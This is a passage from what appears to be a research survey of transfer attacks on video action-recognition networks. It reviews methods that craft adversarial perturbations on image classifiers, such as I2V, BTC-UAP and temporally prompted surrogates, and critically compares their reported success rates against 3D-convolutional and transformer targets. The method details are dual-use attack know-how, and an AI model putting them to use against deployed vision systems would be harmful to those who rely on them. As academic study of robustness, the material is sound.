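A repeated perturbation is practical only if it doesn't have to line up with the video. Kim and colleagues made a 32-frame perturbation on ResNet-101 and tested it on 32-frame UCF-101 videos, shifting it by one to eight frames. The success rate stayed about the same. This is likely given the design, since every perturbation frame has the same task and no frame marks the beginning. The Kinetics-400 results also support it, because the target models there took 64 frames, so each clip contained the perturbation twice.

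They also repeated just 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 of the perturbation's frames. Even two frames, alternating throughout the video, did about as well as all 32. The attack evidently needs only two patterns whose features differ, at least for these targets.

Shifting the starting point does not test how well the alternating pair works when the target skips frames. If the target takes every second frame, the pair becomes constant, as does the sign-changing perturbation in the previous section. A pattern of 32 distinct frames would still leave 16 of them in such a clip. Neighboring frames in the clip would be two apart in the original order, a distance that the temporal loss also covers. If the target took every fourth frame, they would be four apart, which is outside the range of $J$. A test that varied both the spacing between frames and the starting point would show how much this matters.

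The test omits a single BTC-UAP frame repeated throughout the video, which would be a temporally consistent perturbation made with the same method. If it did as well as the alternating pair, the difference between neighbouring frames would contribute nothing.

### Generating perturbations with a network

I2V and the attack by Wang and colleagues run a new search for every video. GCMA (Generative Cross-Modal Attack) instead trains a generator network to turn an image into a perturbation. After training, each new image needs only one pass through the network. Unlike a universal perturbation, its output can depend on the content of the frame.

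*ReToMe-VA* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with GCMA, describes GCMA's generators as trained on ImageNet and able to fool video models. GCMA adds two components that reduce the gap between photographs and video. The first is a random motion module, which, judging by its name, moves a photograph about at random to imitate a clip. This would expose the generator to movement, which the still pseudo-video of Kim and colleagues lacks. The second is a temporal consistency loss on intermediate features, which presumably keeps the features of successive frames similar. If so, GCMA has the opposite aim to Kim and colleagues, though both methods use ImageNet photographs, middle-layer features and an artificial clip.

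A comparison between GCMA and BTC-UAP would therefore be informative, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues include GCMA in their experiments. Zhang, Sun and Fang (2026) have since extended the generator approach to perturbations that work on many videos. Their paper, *A temporal-aware generative network for cross-modal video universal adversarial perturbation generation*, uses a generator designed to take time into account.

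### Should neighbouring frames agree or differ?

The filter example suggests that temporally consistent perturbations should work best against targets that average frames, and temporally inconsistent ones against targets that compare them. These aims only partly conflict, because different pixel patterns can suppress the same clean features. In the earlier example, the frames (1, 0, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 5) barely resemble each other, but their average, (1, 0, 2.5, 2.5), retains almost no support for the true class.

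Several later attacks keep their perturbations consistent across frames. *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (2025) adds a loss that keeps the direction of the attack stable from one frame to the next, because perturbations that push neighbouring frames in very different directions may work against each other. The method also mixes background frames into the video, so its overall gain in transfer does not show how much the consistency loss contributes. Huang and colleagues spread perturbations from some frames to others in their attack on multimodal language models, because the attacker does not know which frames the model will sample. With an image-and-text model as the surrogate, they reached average success rates of about 58 per cent on two sets of questions about videos.

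Gao and colleagues argue for consistency between frames mainly because it makes the changes harder to notice. Their attack edits frames with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise, and does not cap the change to each pixel value. It merges similar pieces of different frames inside the model so that they are processed the same way. Gao and colleagues expect this merging to improve transfer too, for the same reason Wang and colleagues give for blending. With a 50-layer video network as the surrogate, the attack had an average success rate of 54.6 per cent against eight other video models, compared with 37.4 per cent for an earlier diffusion attack applied frame by frame. But the two attacks also differ in how they search and in how they preserve the structure of the picture, and the surrogate was a video model, so the comparison is weak evidence about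 whether an attacker with an image classifier should prefer consistent perturbations.

The experiments with image surrogates are closer to the point, but most of them also change something besides the relation between frames.

| Comparison | Change in success rate (points) | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency loss added to I2V (Wang and colleagues) | −0.6 to +6.1 | No extra forward passes; weight tuned on the targets |
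| Blending added to I2V (Wang and colleagues) | +1.5 to +9.6 | New input pictures and probably more passes |
| BTC-UAP instead of I2V-UAP (Kim and colleagues) | +4.8 to +27.4 | Noise, and more passes per update |
| Two neighbour terms instead of two extra noise terms (Kim and colleagues) | Higher; shown only as a graph | Same number of passes |

Blending is the hardest of these to interpret because blended frames are new pictures, and attacks on image classifiers often transfer better when the search uses varied inputs. The gain might have been just as large if Wang and colleagues had blended each frame with one from an unrelated video, or had used the extra passes on randomly resized versions of the same frame. They distinguish their method from mixing unrelated pictures but do not test that alternative.

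BTC-UAP's large lead over I2V-UAP reflects both the temporal loss and the noise. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues compared six noise terms and no temporal loss with four noise terms and two neighbours, which takes the same amount of computation. The version with neighbours did significantly better. This result and the adjacency loss of Wang and colleagues, which reuses features that I2V already computes, are the best evidence that making frames differ helps in itself. Kim and colleagues chose the number of noise terms and the neighbour distances by success against video models, so the measured gain is probably somewhat inflated.

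Even these two comparisons do not show that the order of the frames matters. A loss that separates neighbouring frames also gives the video a greater variety of patterns, and variety could help on its own, because if one pattern has little effect on a target, another may succeed. The two-frame version of BTC-UAP could be used to separate these explanations. An attacker could alternate its two patterns at every frame, or show one for the first half of the clip and the other for the second half. In a 32-frame clip, both versions would show each pattern 16 times, but the first would change pattern 31 times and the second only once. If differences between neighbouring frames mislead the target, the alternating version should succeed more often.

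## Image models adapted to motion

The attacks described so far leave the image model unchanged and link the frames through the loss. Naseer and colleagues instead add to the model a small trainable module that takes a whole clip, train it to recognise actions, and attack the combined model. They argue that image models lack "dynamic cues", and that a perturbation needs these to mislead a network that relies on motion.

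### From eight frames to eight tokens

The image model is a transformer that, like TimeSformer, cuts each frame into 196 patches. It represents each patch as a vector called a token, which has 768 numbers in the larger models. It computes the label from one extra token, the class token.

The image model could in principle take the patches of all eight frames at once, but attention would then need 64 times as many comparisons in every layer as it does for one frame. Naseer and colleagues avoid most of this cost by giving the image model one complete frame and a one-token summary of each of the eight. A clip passes through the surrogate in four steps:

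1. A new self-attention block takes all 1,568 patches and mixes information between them, including between frames.
2. The surrogate pools the block's 196 outputs for each frame into a single token, called a temporal prompt.
3. The image model receives the eight prompts, the 196 patches of one randomly chosen frame, its usual class token and a new temporal class token, or 206 tokens in all.
4. After the last layer, a new output layer scores the actions from the average of the temporal class token and the eight prompts. The image class token is kept for the attack.

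Seven of the eight frames therefore reach the image model only as 768 numbers each, instead of about 150,000. The new block has to encode any movement of an object across the picture before the pooling, because the prompts no longer have separate values for different places in the frame.

### What is trained, and at what cost

Training updates only the new block, the temporal class token and the new output layer. With DeiT-B, an image transformer trained on ImageNet labels, these make up 7.7 million of the surrogate's 95 million parameters. The image model's accuracy on ImageNet is 81.9 per cent, compared with 81.8 before.

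Naseer and colleagues trained for 15 epochs (passes through the training videos), using 16 A100 GPUs for large datasets such as Kinetics-400 and two for small ones. They do not report how many hours this took. They used the same learning rates and number of epochs as Bertasius and colleagues did for TimeSformer, which took 416 GPU-hours to train on Kinetics-400 with older V100 GPUs.

Once trained, the surrogate takes 34.1 billion operations for a forward pass on eight frames, compared with 140.6 billion for passing the frames through DeiT-B one at a time and 196 billion for TimeSformer. But I2V requires no training or labelled videos.

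### A loss with two parts

The attack maximises the sum of an action loss and a feature loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big)\;-\;\cos\big(c(x+\delta),\,c(x)\big) \quad \text{while} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

where $h$ gives the surrogate's action scores, $y$ is the true action, and $c$ is the image class token after the last layer. The cross-entropy $J$ pushes the surrogate away from the correct action. The cosine term works as in I2V and needs no label. Every frame receives gradients through its prompt, and the randomly chosen frame also receives them through its 196 patches.

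For comparison, Naseer and colleagues attacked the unadapted image models with the cosine term alone, using the class token of each frame. This may be a weak baseline because the class token comes from the last layer, and Wei and colleagues found that I2V transferred best from middle layers, though their image models were convolutional.

### The gain from the prompts

The table shows TimeSformer's adversarial accuracy before and after the surrogates receive prompts. All perturbations have a budget of 16 and cover eight frames. Naseer and colleagues computed them in 20 iterations with momentum and input diversity. DeiT-T and DeiT-S are smaller versions of DeiT-B. DINO and CLIP have the same architecture as DeiT-B, but DINO learned from ImageNet photographs without labels and CLIP by matching pictures with text.

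| Surrogate | UCF-101 (%) | HMDB-51 (%) | Kinetics-400 (%) | Something-Something v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.6 | 59.1 | 75.6 | 45.1 |
| DeiT-T | 75.3 → 62.6 | 28.2 → 16.9 | 59.2 → 48.1 | 24.3 → 20.5 |
| DeiT-S | 76.3 → 54.1 | 29.4 → 12.3 | 57.5 → 42.8 | 24.1 → 17.7 |
| DeiT-B | 75.9 → 55.5 | 28.8 → 12.6 | 57.8 → 40.6 | 24.5 → 16.8 |
| DINO | 64.9 → 45.2 | 23.1 → 7.3 | 51.8 → 35.8 | 22.6 → 15.8 |
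| CLIP | 78.0 → 73.4 | 29.5 → 22.7 | 61.0 → 56.7 | 26.9 → 25.1 |

The prompts strengthened the attack in all 20 comparisons. On Kinetics-400, they raised the success rate (converted as in the first section) from about 32 to 53 per cent with DINO, from 24 to 46 with DeiT-B, and from 19 to 25 with CLIP. They also strengthened the same attack on a 3D ResNet.

Without prompts, the size of the DeiT model made little difference. With prompts, the two larger versions, DeiT-S and DeiT-B, did clearly better than DeiT-T, though DeiT-B beat DeiT-S on only two of the four datasets. The larger models also recognised actions better after training, with accuracy on clean Kinetics-400 videos of 44.6 per cent for DeiT-T, 53.0 for DeiT-S and 57.0 for DeiT-B.

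### Why CLIP adapts best and transfers worst

CLIP is an exception to this pattern. With prompts, it classified 67.3 per cent of Kinetics-400 videos correctly, ten percentage points more than DINO or DeiT-B, and it also had the highest accuracy on the other three datasets. But its perturbations were the least effective against TimeSformer on all four datasets.

Naseer and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards text. CLIP's training aligns its image features with caption features, and perturbations made on the original CLIP model contain shapes that look like writing. These shapes may disturb CLIP strongly but have little effect on a network that never learned from captions. To measure the bias, they compared each model's image features for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with CLIP's text features for the correct category. The average cosine similarity was 0.31 for CLIP, 0.005 for DeiT-B and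 0.002 for DINO.

These numbers do not measure how much text influences each model. CLIP is trained to align its image and text features, but the features of DeiT-B and DINO were never aligned with CLIP's text encoder. The cosine similarity between their features and CLIP's text features would be near zero even if they contained the same information as CLIP's image features. The writing-like shapes are more suggestive, but they come from a few examples.

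CLIP may also be a poor match for this target. TimeSformer starts from an image transformer trained on ImageNet, as DeiT and DINO were, while CLIP was trained on images and text from the web. CLIP can be an effective surrogate for other targets. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) perturbed images using only CLIP's image encoder, with a budget of 8, and fooled more than 20 models that build on CLIP for segmentation, object detection, captioning and answering questions about images. Since many of these tasks are very different from CLIP's training task, a shared encoder seems to matter more than a shared task.

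The attack of Hu and colleagues also differs in its loss, which turns the features of every patch in every layer, not just the final class token. CLIP's training aligns that final token with text, so a loss that uses it may bring out whatever text bias the model has. Attacking a video model that starts from CLIP's weights could separate the two explanations. If CLIP then became the best of the three surrogates, its weakness against TimeSformer would be mostly due to a poor match between the two models.

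DINO was the strongest surrogate even without prompts, so its lead does not depend on motion. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) reports that, on photographs, self-supervised training increased transfer in both directions between transformers and a convolutional network. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) obtained strong transfer to various image models by disrupting the features of self-supervised transformers. The cosine loss may also suit DINO particularly well, because DINO learns without category labels, by making its outputs for different crops of a photograph agree.

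An attacker could combine DeiT-B, DINO and CLIP, but Naseer and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether this helps. They recommend this ensemble in their main text, while in their appendix they describe it as weaker than an ensemble of the three DeiT models and attribute this to CLIP's text bias.

### How much motion the surrogate learns

With all three surrogates (DeiT-B, DINO and CLIP), prompts raised the attack success rate least on Something-Something v2. Models that process frames separately do worst on this dataset, so prompts should help most there if they work by capturing motion. With DeiT-B, prompts added 17 points on Something-Something v2, compared with 23 on UCF-101 and on Kinetics-400 and 27 on HMDB-51. Part of the reason is that the plain attacks already succeeded often on Something-Something v2, which left less room for improvement. But even as a share of the videos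 on which the plain attack had failed, the gain for all three surrogates was about the same as on Kinetics-400.

The adapted surrogates may never have learned the motion that Something-Something v2 requires. They recognised the action in only 17.5 per cent of clean videos with DeiT-B, 17.4 with DINO and 19.9 with CLIP. For comparison, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *AIM*, froze an image transformer of the same size, averaged its outputs over eight frames and trained only a new output layer, which gave 15.1 per cent accuracy. Adding small trainable modules to adapt the spatial features raised this to 36.7. When they also reused the frozen attention layers to compare frames, again with small trainable modules, accuracy rose to 61.2 per cent. The pretraining and testing differ somewhat, but the adapted surrogates are much closer to a model with no temporal processing than to one that handles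 motion well.

Naseer and colleagues also tested the adapted models on shuffled frames. Accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points, and for DINO and CLIP on HMDB-51 it rose slightly. They present this as robustness to temporal variation. It also means that the models hardly use the order of the frames, which casts some doubt on the claim that the models learn motion.

The design may even prevent the surrogate from using frame order. Self-attention treats its input as an unordered set unless something marks each token's position, and Naseer and colleagues describe no marker for a frame's place in time. Without one, shuffling a clip would only reorder the prompts, and their average would stay the same as long as the same complete frame was chosen. The small differences in accuracy could then come from the random sampling of frames.

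Shuffled frames still contain some information about motion. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that recognition was better when a random order happened to leave short runs of frames in a consistent direction. A model can also compare frames without information about their order. When Bertasius and colleagues removed TimeSformer's position embeddings for time but kept those for space, its accuracy on Something-Something v2 was 52.5 per cent, seven points below the full model but well above the 36.6 per cent of the version with no attention between frames. The prompts could therefore carry information about how frames differ even if they carry none about which came first. The low accuracy obtained with the prompts on Something-Something v2 suggests that they carry little of either.

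### What else the adapted surrogate has

Besides the prompts, the adapted surrogate has three advantages over the plain one. It has trained on the target's training videos, its output classes are the target's actions, and its loss uses the correct label of the attacked video. Any of these could strengthen the attack without any contribution from motion. For example, an output layer for the right actions lets the attacker directly weaken the features that support "playing basketball", even if those features come from a single frame.

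In an appendix test, Naseer and colleagues removed all three by training the prompts on one dataset, attacking target models trained on another, and using only the cosine loss. The table compares the resulting adversarial accuracy with that of plain DINO and of DINO with prompts trained on the target's own dataset.

| Target and test videos | Plain DINO (%) | Prompts from Kinetics-400 (%) | Prompts from Something-Something v2 (%) | Prompts from the target's dataset (%) |
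|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer, UCF-101 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 62.9 | 45.2 |
| TimeSformer, HMDB-51 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 21.6 | 7.3 |
| 3D ResNet, UCF-101 | 43.5 | 41.5 | 42.6 | 32.2 |
| 3D ResNet, HMDB-51 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 10.6 |

Almost all of the gain over plain DINO disappears when the prompts are trained on a dataset other than the target's. Against TimeSformer on UCF-101, prompts trained on the target's dataset lowered accuracy by 19.7 points more than plain DINO did, while prompts trained on Kinetics-400 lowered it by only 1.7 points more. Across all eight comparisons, prompts from another dataset kept between 1 and 18 per cent of the gain. Their advantage over plain DINO never exceeded two points, which could easily be chance on about 1,500 videos, although all eight differences favoured the prompts.

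General knowledge of how things move should carry over at least partly from one set of videos to another, and Kinetics-400 covers many of the same kinds of action as UCF-101. The result is therefore strong evidence that most of the prompts' effect comes from the match with the target's task. The test removes the data, the action list and the label loss together, so it does not show which part of the match is responsible. Using only the cosine loss to attack the surrogate trained on the target's dataset would show how much the label loss contributes.

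A more direct control would be a surrogate with no temporal processing. The attacker could train a new output layer on the average of a frozen DINO's frame features, as Yang and colleagues did with their simplest model, and attack the resulting model with the same two-part loss. Any advantage the prompts had over this surrogate would be due to the mixing of frames. Naseer and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

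Naseer and colleagues' strongest evidence for motion comes from adding prompts. When they increased the number of frames and prompts from eight to 16, TimeSformer's accuracy on Kinetics-400 under attacks made on DeiT-B fell slightly, from 40.6 to 38.7 per cent, and with 32 it fell to 23.1. The results for DINO were similar, falling from 35.8 to 35.3 and then 22.6 per cent. They conclude that more temporal information makes the attack transfer better. But they increased the number of training frames along with the number of prompts, so the surrogate also learned from more pictures. The improvement was also large on UCF-101, where accuracy under attacks made on DeiT-B fell from 55.5 to 21.5 per cent, even though still frames are nearly sufficient for that dataset. It is also unclear how many frames the target received in these tests. A fair comparison would keep the training frames fixed and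 vary only the number of prompts made from them.

Updating all the weights, not just the new parts, also gave evidence against motion as the explanation. It made the surrogates more accurate on videos but weakened the attacks from DINO, which left TimeSformer with 56.3 per cent accuracy on UCF-101, compared with 45.2 when the image model stayed frozen. With DeiT-B the figures were 59.3 and 55.5, and on HMDB-51 there was practically no difference. Naseer and colleagues explain that full training damages the original image features, on which the cosine loss depends. That fits the greater weakening with DINO, whose features were learned without labels. The fully trained surrogates still produced much stronger attacks on UCF-101 than the plain image models, which left TimeSformer at 64.9 per cent with DINO and 75.9 with DeiT-B. The two parts of the loss therefore seem to complement each other,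 with much of the benefit coming from the part that uses action labels.

Prompts can also help without motion, as a variant for still photographs shows. Naseer and colleagues trained prompts on ImageNet at several resolutions, from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels, and attacked the resulting models together. With DeiT-B, this fooled eight image models 1.3 to 16.7 points more often than an earlier attack. They say the change of scale imitates a changing scene. A simpler explanation is that varied inputs and several surrogates reduce overfitting, as they do in other transfer attacks. The same could be true of prompts trained on video.

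### Is it still an image surrogate?

The adapted model is a video surrogate by the definition used here, because it takes clips. It also needs labelled videos for training. But it remains an image model in the sense that more than nine tenths of its parameters come unchanged from training on photographs, and it can still classify a photograph.

The boundary between image and video models is not sharp, since TimeSformer also begins with image weights. Yang and colleagues reached 87.5 per cent on Kinetics-400 with a frozen image transformer and 38 million trainable parameters, and few people would call the result an image classifier. For an attacker, the practical difference is what they need to build the surrogate. Anyone who has the target's training videos, its list of actions and 16 A100 GPUs could also train a complete video model. The prompts reduce the computation but not the data needed.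 Therefore, only the rows for the unadapted models show what an attacker with just an image classifier can achieve.

Later researchers seem not to have used temporal prompts on frozen image models to attack video networks. Huang and colleagues used an unadapted image-and-text model to attack video language models. They argue that perturbations made on one video encoder overfit to how that encoder extracts features, and that lower-level image features transfer better.

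*From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) instead starts from openly available video foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for general use. It attacks systems that others have fine-tuned from these models. The attacker has the original model but does not know the target's task, training data or architecture, and cannot query the target. The paper attributes failed transfer to mismatched gradients, since fine-tuning and new output layers change the direction in which a perturbation does the most harm. If this also applies to image surrogates, training a surrogate on the target's videos and labels would help attacks transfer by bringing the surrogate's gradients closer to the target's, whether or not it learns anything about motion.

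## Measured transfer to 3D-convolutional and transformer targets

The success rate of the same perturbations can vary widely between video models. On Kinetics-400, I2V perturbations made on ResNet-101 fooled TPN-50 on 90 per cent of the videos but NL-101 on only 56 per cent. The surrogate, the perturbation budget and the videos were the same, so the difference comes from the targets.

### Six networks built on 3D ResNets

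Wei and colleagues attacked six targets, all with a 3D ResNet backbone. The table lists them by accuracy on clean videos, which gives the same order on both datasets. "Mean" is the average success rate over the four image surrogates AlexNet, ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and VGG-16.

| Target | Kinetics-400: clean accuracy (%) | Success with ResNet-101 (%) | Mean success (%) | UCF-101: clean accuracy (%) | Success with ResNet-101 (%) | Mean success (%) |
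|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL-50 | 75.2 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 81.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| NL-101 | 75.8 | 56.3 | 44.3 | 82.2 | 71.3 | 52.2 |
| SlowFast-50 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 63.9 | 85.3 | 57.4 | 44.6 |
| SlowFast-101 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 64.1 | 86.1 | 50.5 | 37.9 |
| TPN-50 | 78.9 | 90.3 | 72.2 | 87.1 | 71.3 | 46.0 |
| TPN-101 | 79.7 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 90.3 | 61.4 | 33.9 |

Which architecture is hardest to attack depends on the dataset. NL-101 was the hardest target on Kinetics-400 for every surrogate and for the ensemble of all four, but on UCF-101 it tied with TPN-50 as the easiest target when ResNet-101 was the surrogate. By mean success, TPN-101 was the second easiest target on Kinetics-400 and the hardest on UCF-101.

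Kinetics-400 has four times as many actions as UCF-101, so there are more wrong labels a model could easily give a perturbed video. This may be why every surrogate fooled the SlowFast and TPN models more often on Kinetics-400. But every surrogate fooled NL-101 less often on Kinetics-400, which the number of actions can't explain. The frame spacing also differs, since UCF-101 clips use 32 consecutive frames and Kinetics-400 clips use every second frame of a longer stretch. Wei and colleagues did not vary the spacing separately, so its effect is unknown.

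Networks with higher clean accuracy were mostly harder to fool on UCF-101 but mostly easier to fool on Kinetics-400, so clean accuracy does not predict vulnerability either. Depth was a more consistent predictor. The 50-layer version of a network was easier to fool than the 101-layer version in 21 of the 24 comparisons (three architectures, four surrogates and two datasets), although often by only a few points.

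Linking the frames hardly changes the ranking of the targets. *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* lists results by target for I2V and for the attack by Wang and colleagues, which blends frames and pushes neighbouring frames apart. On Kinetics-400, averaged over the four surrogates, Wang and colleagues' attack had a higher success rate than I2V by 10 points against NL-101 and by 5 against TPN-50, but NL-101 had more room for improvement. As a share of the videos on which I2V had failed, the gain was between 18 and 22 per cent for all six targets. If the attack exploited a weakness in one way of combining frames, the gain should have varied more between these architectures.

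### TimeSformer and a 3D ResNet

Naseer and colleagues compared a video transformer with a 3D-convolutional network under the same perturbations. The table shows their results for DINO without temporal prompts, using momentum and input diversity. The share of correct answers lost is the success rate, calculated with the conversion in the first section.

| Dataset | TimeSformer accuracy, clean → attacked (%) | Correct answers lost (%) | 3D ResNet accuracy, clean → attacked (%) | Correct answers lost (%) |
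|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 90.6 → 64.9 | 28.4 | 79.9 → 43.5 | 45.6 |
| HMDB-51 | 59.1 → 23.1 | 60.9 | 45.4 → 16.7 | 63.2 |
| Kinetics-400 | 75.6 → 51.8 | 31.5 | 60.5 → 27.6 | 54.4 |
| Something-Something v2 | 45.1 → 22.6 | 49.9 | 26.7 → 13.7 | 48.7 |

Naseer and colleagues conclude that divided space-time attention is more robust than 3D convolution. Their results on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400 support this for all five image surrogates. On Kinetics-400, the 3D ResNet lost 23 to 30 percentage points more of its correct answers than TimeSformer. The difference shrinks to between 2 and 12 points on HMDB-51. It reverses on Something-Something v2, where TimeSformer lost 1 to 7 points more than the 3D ResNet with all five surrogates.

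All five surrogates were image transformers, but their perturbations did more damage to the convolutional network than to the transformer on three of the four datasets, so a similar architecture again did not guarantee better transfer.

The size of TimeSformer's advantage also depends on the attack algorithm. On Kinetics-400, a single FGSM step on DeiT-B made the 3D ResNet misclassify 63 per cent of the videos it had classified correctly, compared with 24 per cent for TimeSformer, a gap of 39 points. Momentum with input diversity fooled TimeSformer at the same rate but the 3D ResNet less often, which narrowed the gap to 26 points. With PGD, the gap was 16 points. FGSM makes the largest changes to the pixels, so the 3D ResNet may be less robust than TimeSformer to strong pixel noise.

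Transfer also differs greatly between convolutional networks. In an appendix, Naseer and colleagues attacked I3D as well, using DINO with prompts trained on Kinetics-400 and a loss that needs no action label. Against the other two targets, prompts trained on a dataset other than the target's added little to plain DINO. The table gives accuracy on UCF-101 and HMDB-51.

| Target | UCF-101, clean → attacked (%) | HMDB-51, clean → attacked (%) |
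|---|---|---|
| I3D | 79.7 → 13.2 | 43.8 → 8.4 |
| 3D ResNet | 79.9 → 41.5 | 45.4 → 15.8 |
| TimeSformer | 90.6 → 63.2 | 59.1 → 22.9 |

On clean UCF-101 videos, I3D and the 3D ResNet are equally accurate. Under attack they differ by 28 points, more than the 22 points between the 3D ResNet and TimeSformer. Comparing one convolutional network with one transformer is therefore weak evidence about convolution and attention in general. If Naseer and colleagues had used I3D as their only convolutional target, attention would have appeared far more robust than it does in comparison with the 3D ResNet. The original I3D was initialised with ImageNet filters, which might explain I3D's weakness, but Naseer and colleagues do not say how they initialised theirs.

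### Whether motion protects a target

TimeSformer lost half of its correct answers on Something-Something v2, compared with less than a third on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. If perturbations made on image surrogates disturbed only the appearance of single frames, a network that recognises actions by motion should resist them. The loss would then be smallest on Something-Something v2, where still frames are least informative.

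Wei and colleagues also expect motion to affect transfer, arguing that Kinetics-400 contains richer motion than UCF-101 and that image models are unlikely to capture it. They use this to explain why one video surrogate did better than their image ensemble on Kinetics-400. But the ensemble was more successful on Kinetics-400 than on UCF-101 against all targets except the two NL models.

In the results of Naseer and colleagues, the 3D ResNet's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on Something-Something v2, compared with 29 to 36 on the other datasets. As a share of the model's correct answers, however, the loss on Something-Something v2 was close to that on UCF-101.

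The 3D ResNet is a poor test of motion. Its accuracy on clean videos is 26.7 per cent, below the 36.6 per cent that Bertasius and colleagues reached on this dataset with a TimeSformer that never compares frames. The protocols differ, but a network this weak may recognise mostly the videos in which a single frame is enough to identify the action. TimeSformer, at 45.1 per cent, is more informative, but it is also well below the 59.5 per cent that Bertasius and colleagues report for the same design.

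Low accuracy may make a target easier to fool. A network that is often wrong is probably also often right by only a narrow margin, so a small disturbance changes the label. The losses partly fit this explanation, since both targets lost a larger share of their accuracy on HMDB-51 than on Kinetics-400 or UCF-101, where they are more accurate. But both are least accurate on Something-Something v2 and still lost a smaller share there than on HMDB-51. Motion may therefore offer some protection that low accuracy partly hides. With two targets and four datasets, this is no more than a possibility.

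There are also two reasons to expect no protection. First, a network must find a hand and a cup in several frames before it can recognise that the hand moves the cup from left to right, and a perturbation that disturbs each frame's features can stop it from finding them. Second, frame-wise perturbations differ somewhat between frames, and an operation that subtracts neighbouring frames can amplify these differences, as the filter example showed.

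A cleaner test would use two versions of TimeSformer on Something-Something v2, one with temporal attention and one without. Videos that both versions classify correctly can be recognized with little motion information, while those that only the full version gets right probably require it. If perturbations made on image surrogates fooled the full version less often on the second group, even among videos with similar margins, that would indicate that motion offers protection. Naseer and colleagues do not split their videos this way.

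### Video Swin and other newer targets

Image-surrogate results for other video transformers are scarce. *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* tests the image-model ensembles from the extended version of I2V on four transformers trained on Kinetics-400, though its own method starts from video surrogates.

| Target | How it combines frames | Equal weights (%) | Adaptive weights (%) |
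|---|---|---|---|
| VTN (Video Transformer Network) | Attention over the features of a 2D image network | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| TimeSformer | Attention over time, then over space | 42.0 | 43.8 |
| Motionformer | Attention along the paths of moving objects | 36.8 | 39.5 |
| Video Swin | Attention within local windows | 56.3 | 55.5 |

All eight success rates are below the 65 to 88 per cent that Wei and colleagues' simpler ensemble reached against six 3D-convolutional targets on Kinetics-400. Naseer and colleagues also found transformers harder to fool on this dataset. But the ensemble behind the eight rates apparently consists of the same four convolutional image models as before, so it may suit convolutional targets better. Testing an ensemble that also contains image transformers would show how much of the gap this explains.

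VTN and Video Swin were equally easy to fool, and Motionformer, which follows movement most explicitly, was the hardest. VTN's result makes sense because it processes each frame with an image network before combining them. The difference between VTN and Motionformer is what one would expect if following motion offered some protection, but Video Swin doesn't fit this pattern because its attention windows extend over time. Each design is represented by a single trained network, so a difference in training could also have produced this order.

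Both groups attacked TimeSformer. The convolutional ensemble fooled it on 42 to 44 per cent of the Kinetics-400 videos, while the best single image transformer of Naseer and colleagues reached 31.5 per cent. The ensemble uses several models and attacks their middle layers, whereas Naseer and colleagues used only the final class token, so the gap need not mean that convolutional surrogates are better.

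The next table gives the success rates for each combination of target and dataset. For NL, SlowFast and TPN, it gives the range for I2V with ResNet-101. The rates for the 3D ResNet and TimeSformer come from DINO without prompts, and those for I3D come from DINO with prompts trained on Kinetics-400. The rates for VTN, Motionformer and Video Swin come from the equal-weight ensemble. A dash marks a combination that none of these experiments covers.

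| Target | UCF-101 (%) | HMDB-51 (%) | Kinetics-400 (%) | Something-Something v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL, SlowFast, TPN | 50–71 | – | 56–90 | – |
| I3D | 83 | 81 | – | – |
| 3D ResNet | 46 | 63 | 54 | 49 |
| TimeSformer | 28 | 61 | 31 | 50 |
| VTN | – | – | 54 | – |
| Motionformer | – | – | 37 | – |
| Video Swin | – | – | 56 | – |
| VideoMAE, UniFormer, MViTv2 | – | – | – | – |

The gaps on Something-Something v2 matter most, because motion counts most on that dataset and the results cover only two rather weak models. The lack of results for VideoMAE is also serious, because VideoMAE learns from videos by filling in hidden patches, so its features come from a different kind of training than an ImageNet classifier's. *From Pretrain to Pain* uses VideoMAE as the surrogate, not as a target. Some recent work with image surrogates has moved on to other targets, such as the video language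 models that Huang and colleagues attacked.

### Attacks with the target's own weights

VCR-Bench, the 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, contains 30 video models, including VideoMAE, UniFormer, MViTv2 and Video Swin, but it does not fill the gaps in the table. None of its 14 attacks is I2V or one of its relatives, and its main results come from targeted attacks that adapt to the model under attack, with a budget of 8 for white-box attacks. It does include the background-mixing attack, which transfers from video surrogates, but the published tables contain no separate results for it.

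Plinskiy and colleagues report the average success rate over all attacks for 19 models, counting only videos that each model classifies correctly without perturbation. Some of their results follow.

| Model | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 49.5 |
| TSM | 54.9 |
| TSN | 58.4 |
| TPN | 59.6 |
| Video Swin | 62.0 |
| TSM with non-local blocks | 64.2 |
| TimeSformer | 66.1 |
| MViTv2 | 67.6 |
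| UniFormer | 68.4 |
| VideoMAE | 69.1 |
| R(2+1)D | 76.9 |

Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that the choice between convolution and attention matters less than how a model combines information across frames. There is good evidence that the choice between convolution and attention matters little, since the average attack success rate is 64 per cent against the seven convolutional networks and 66 per cent against the twelve transformers and hybrids. The importance of how models combine frames is less certain. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that structured and adaptive temporal mechanisms may make models more robust, but the attack has its third-lowest success rate against TSN, which does little more than average its predictions over sampled frames, and adding non-local blocks to TSM raised the success rate by nine points.

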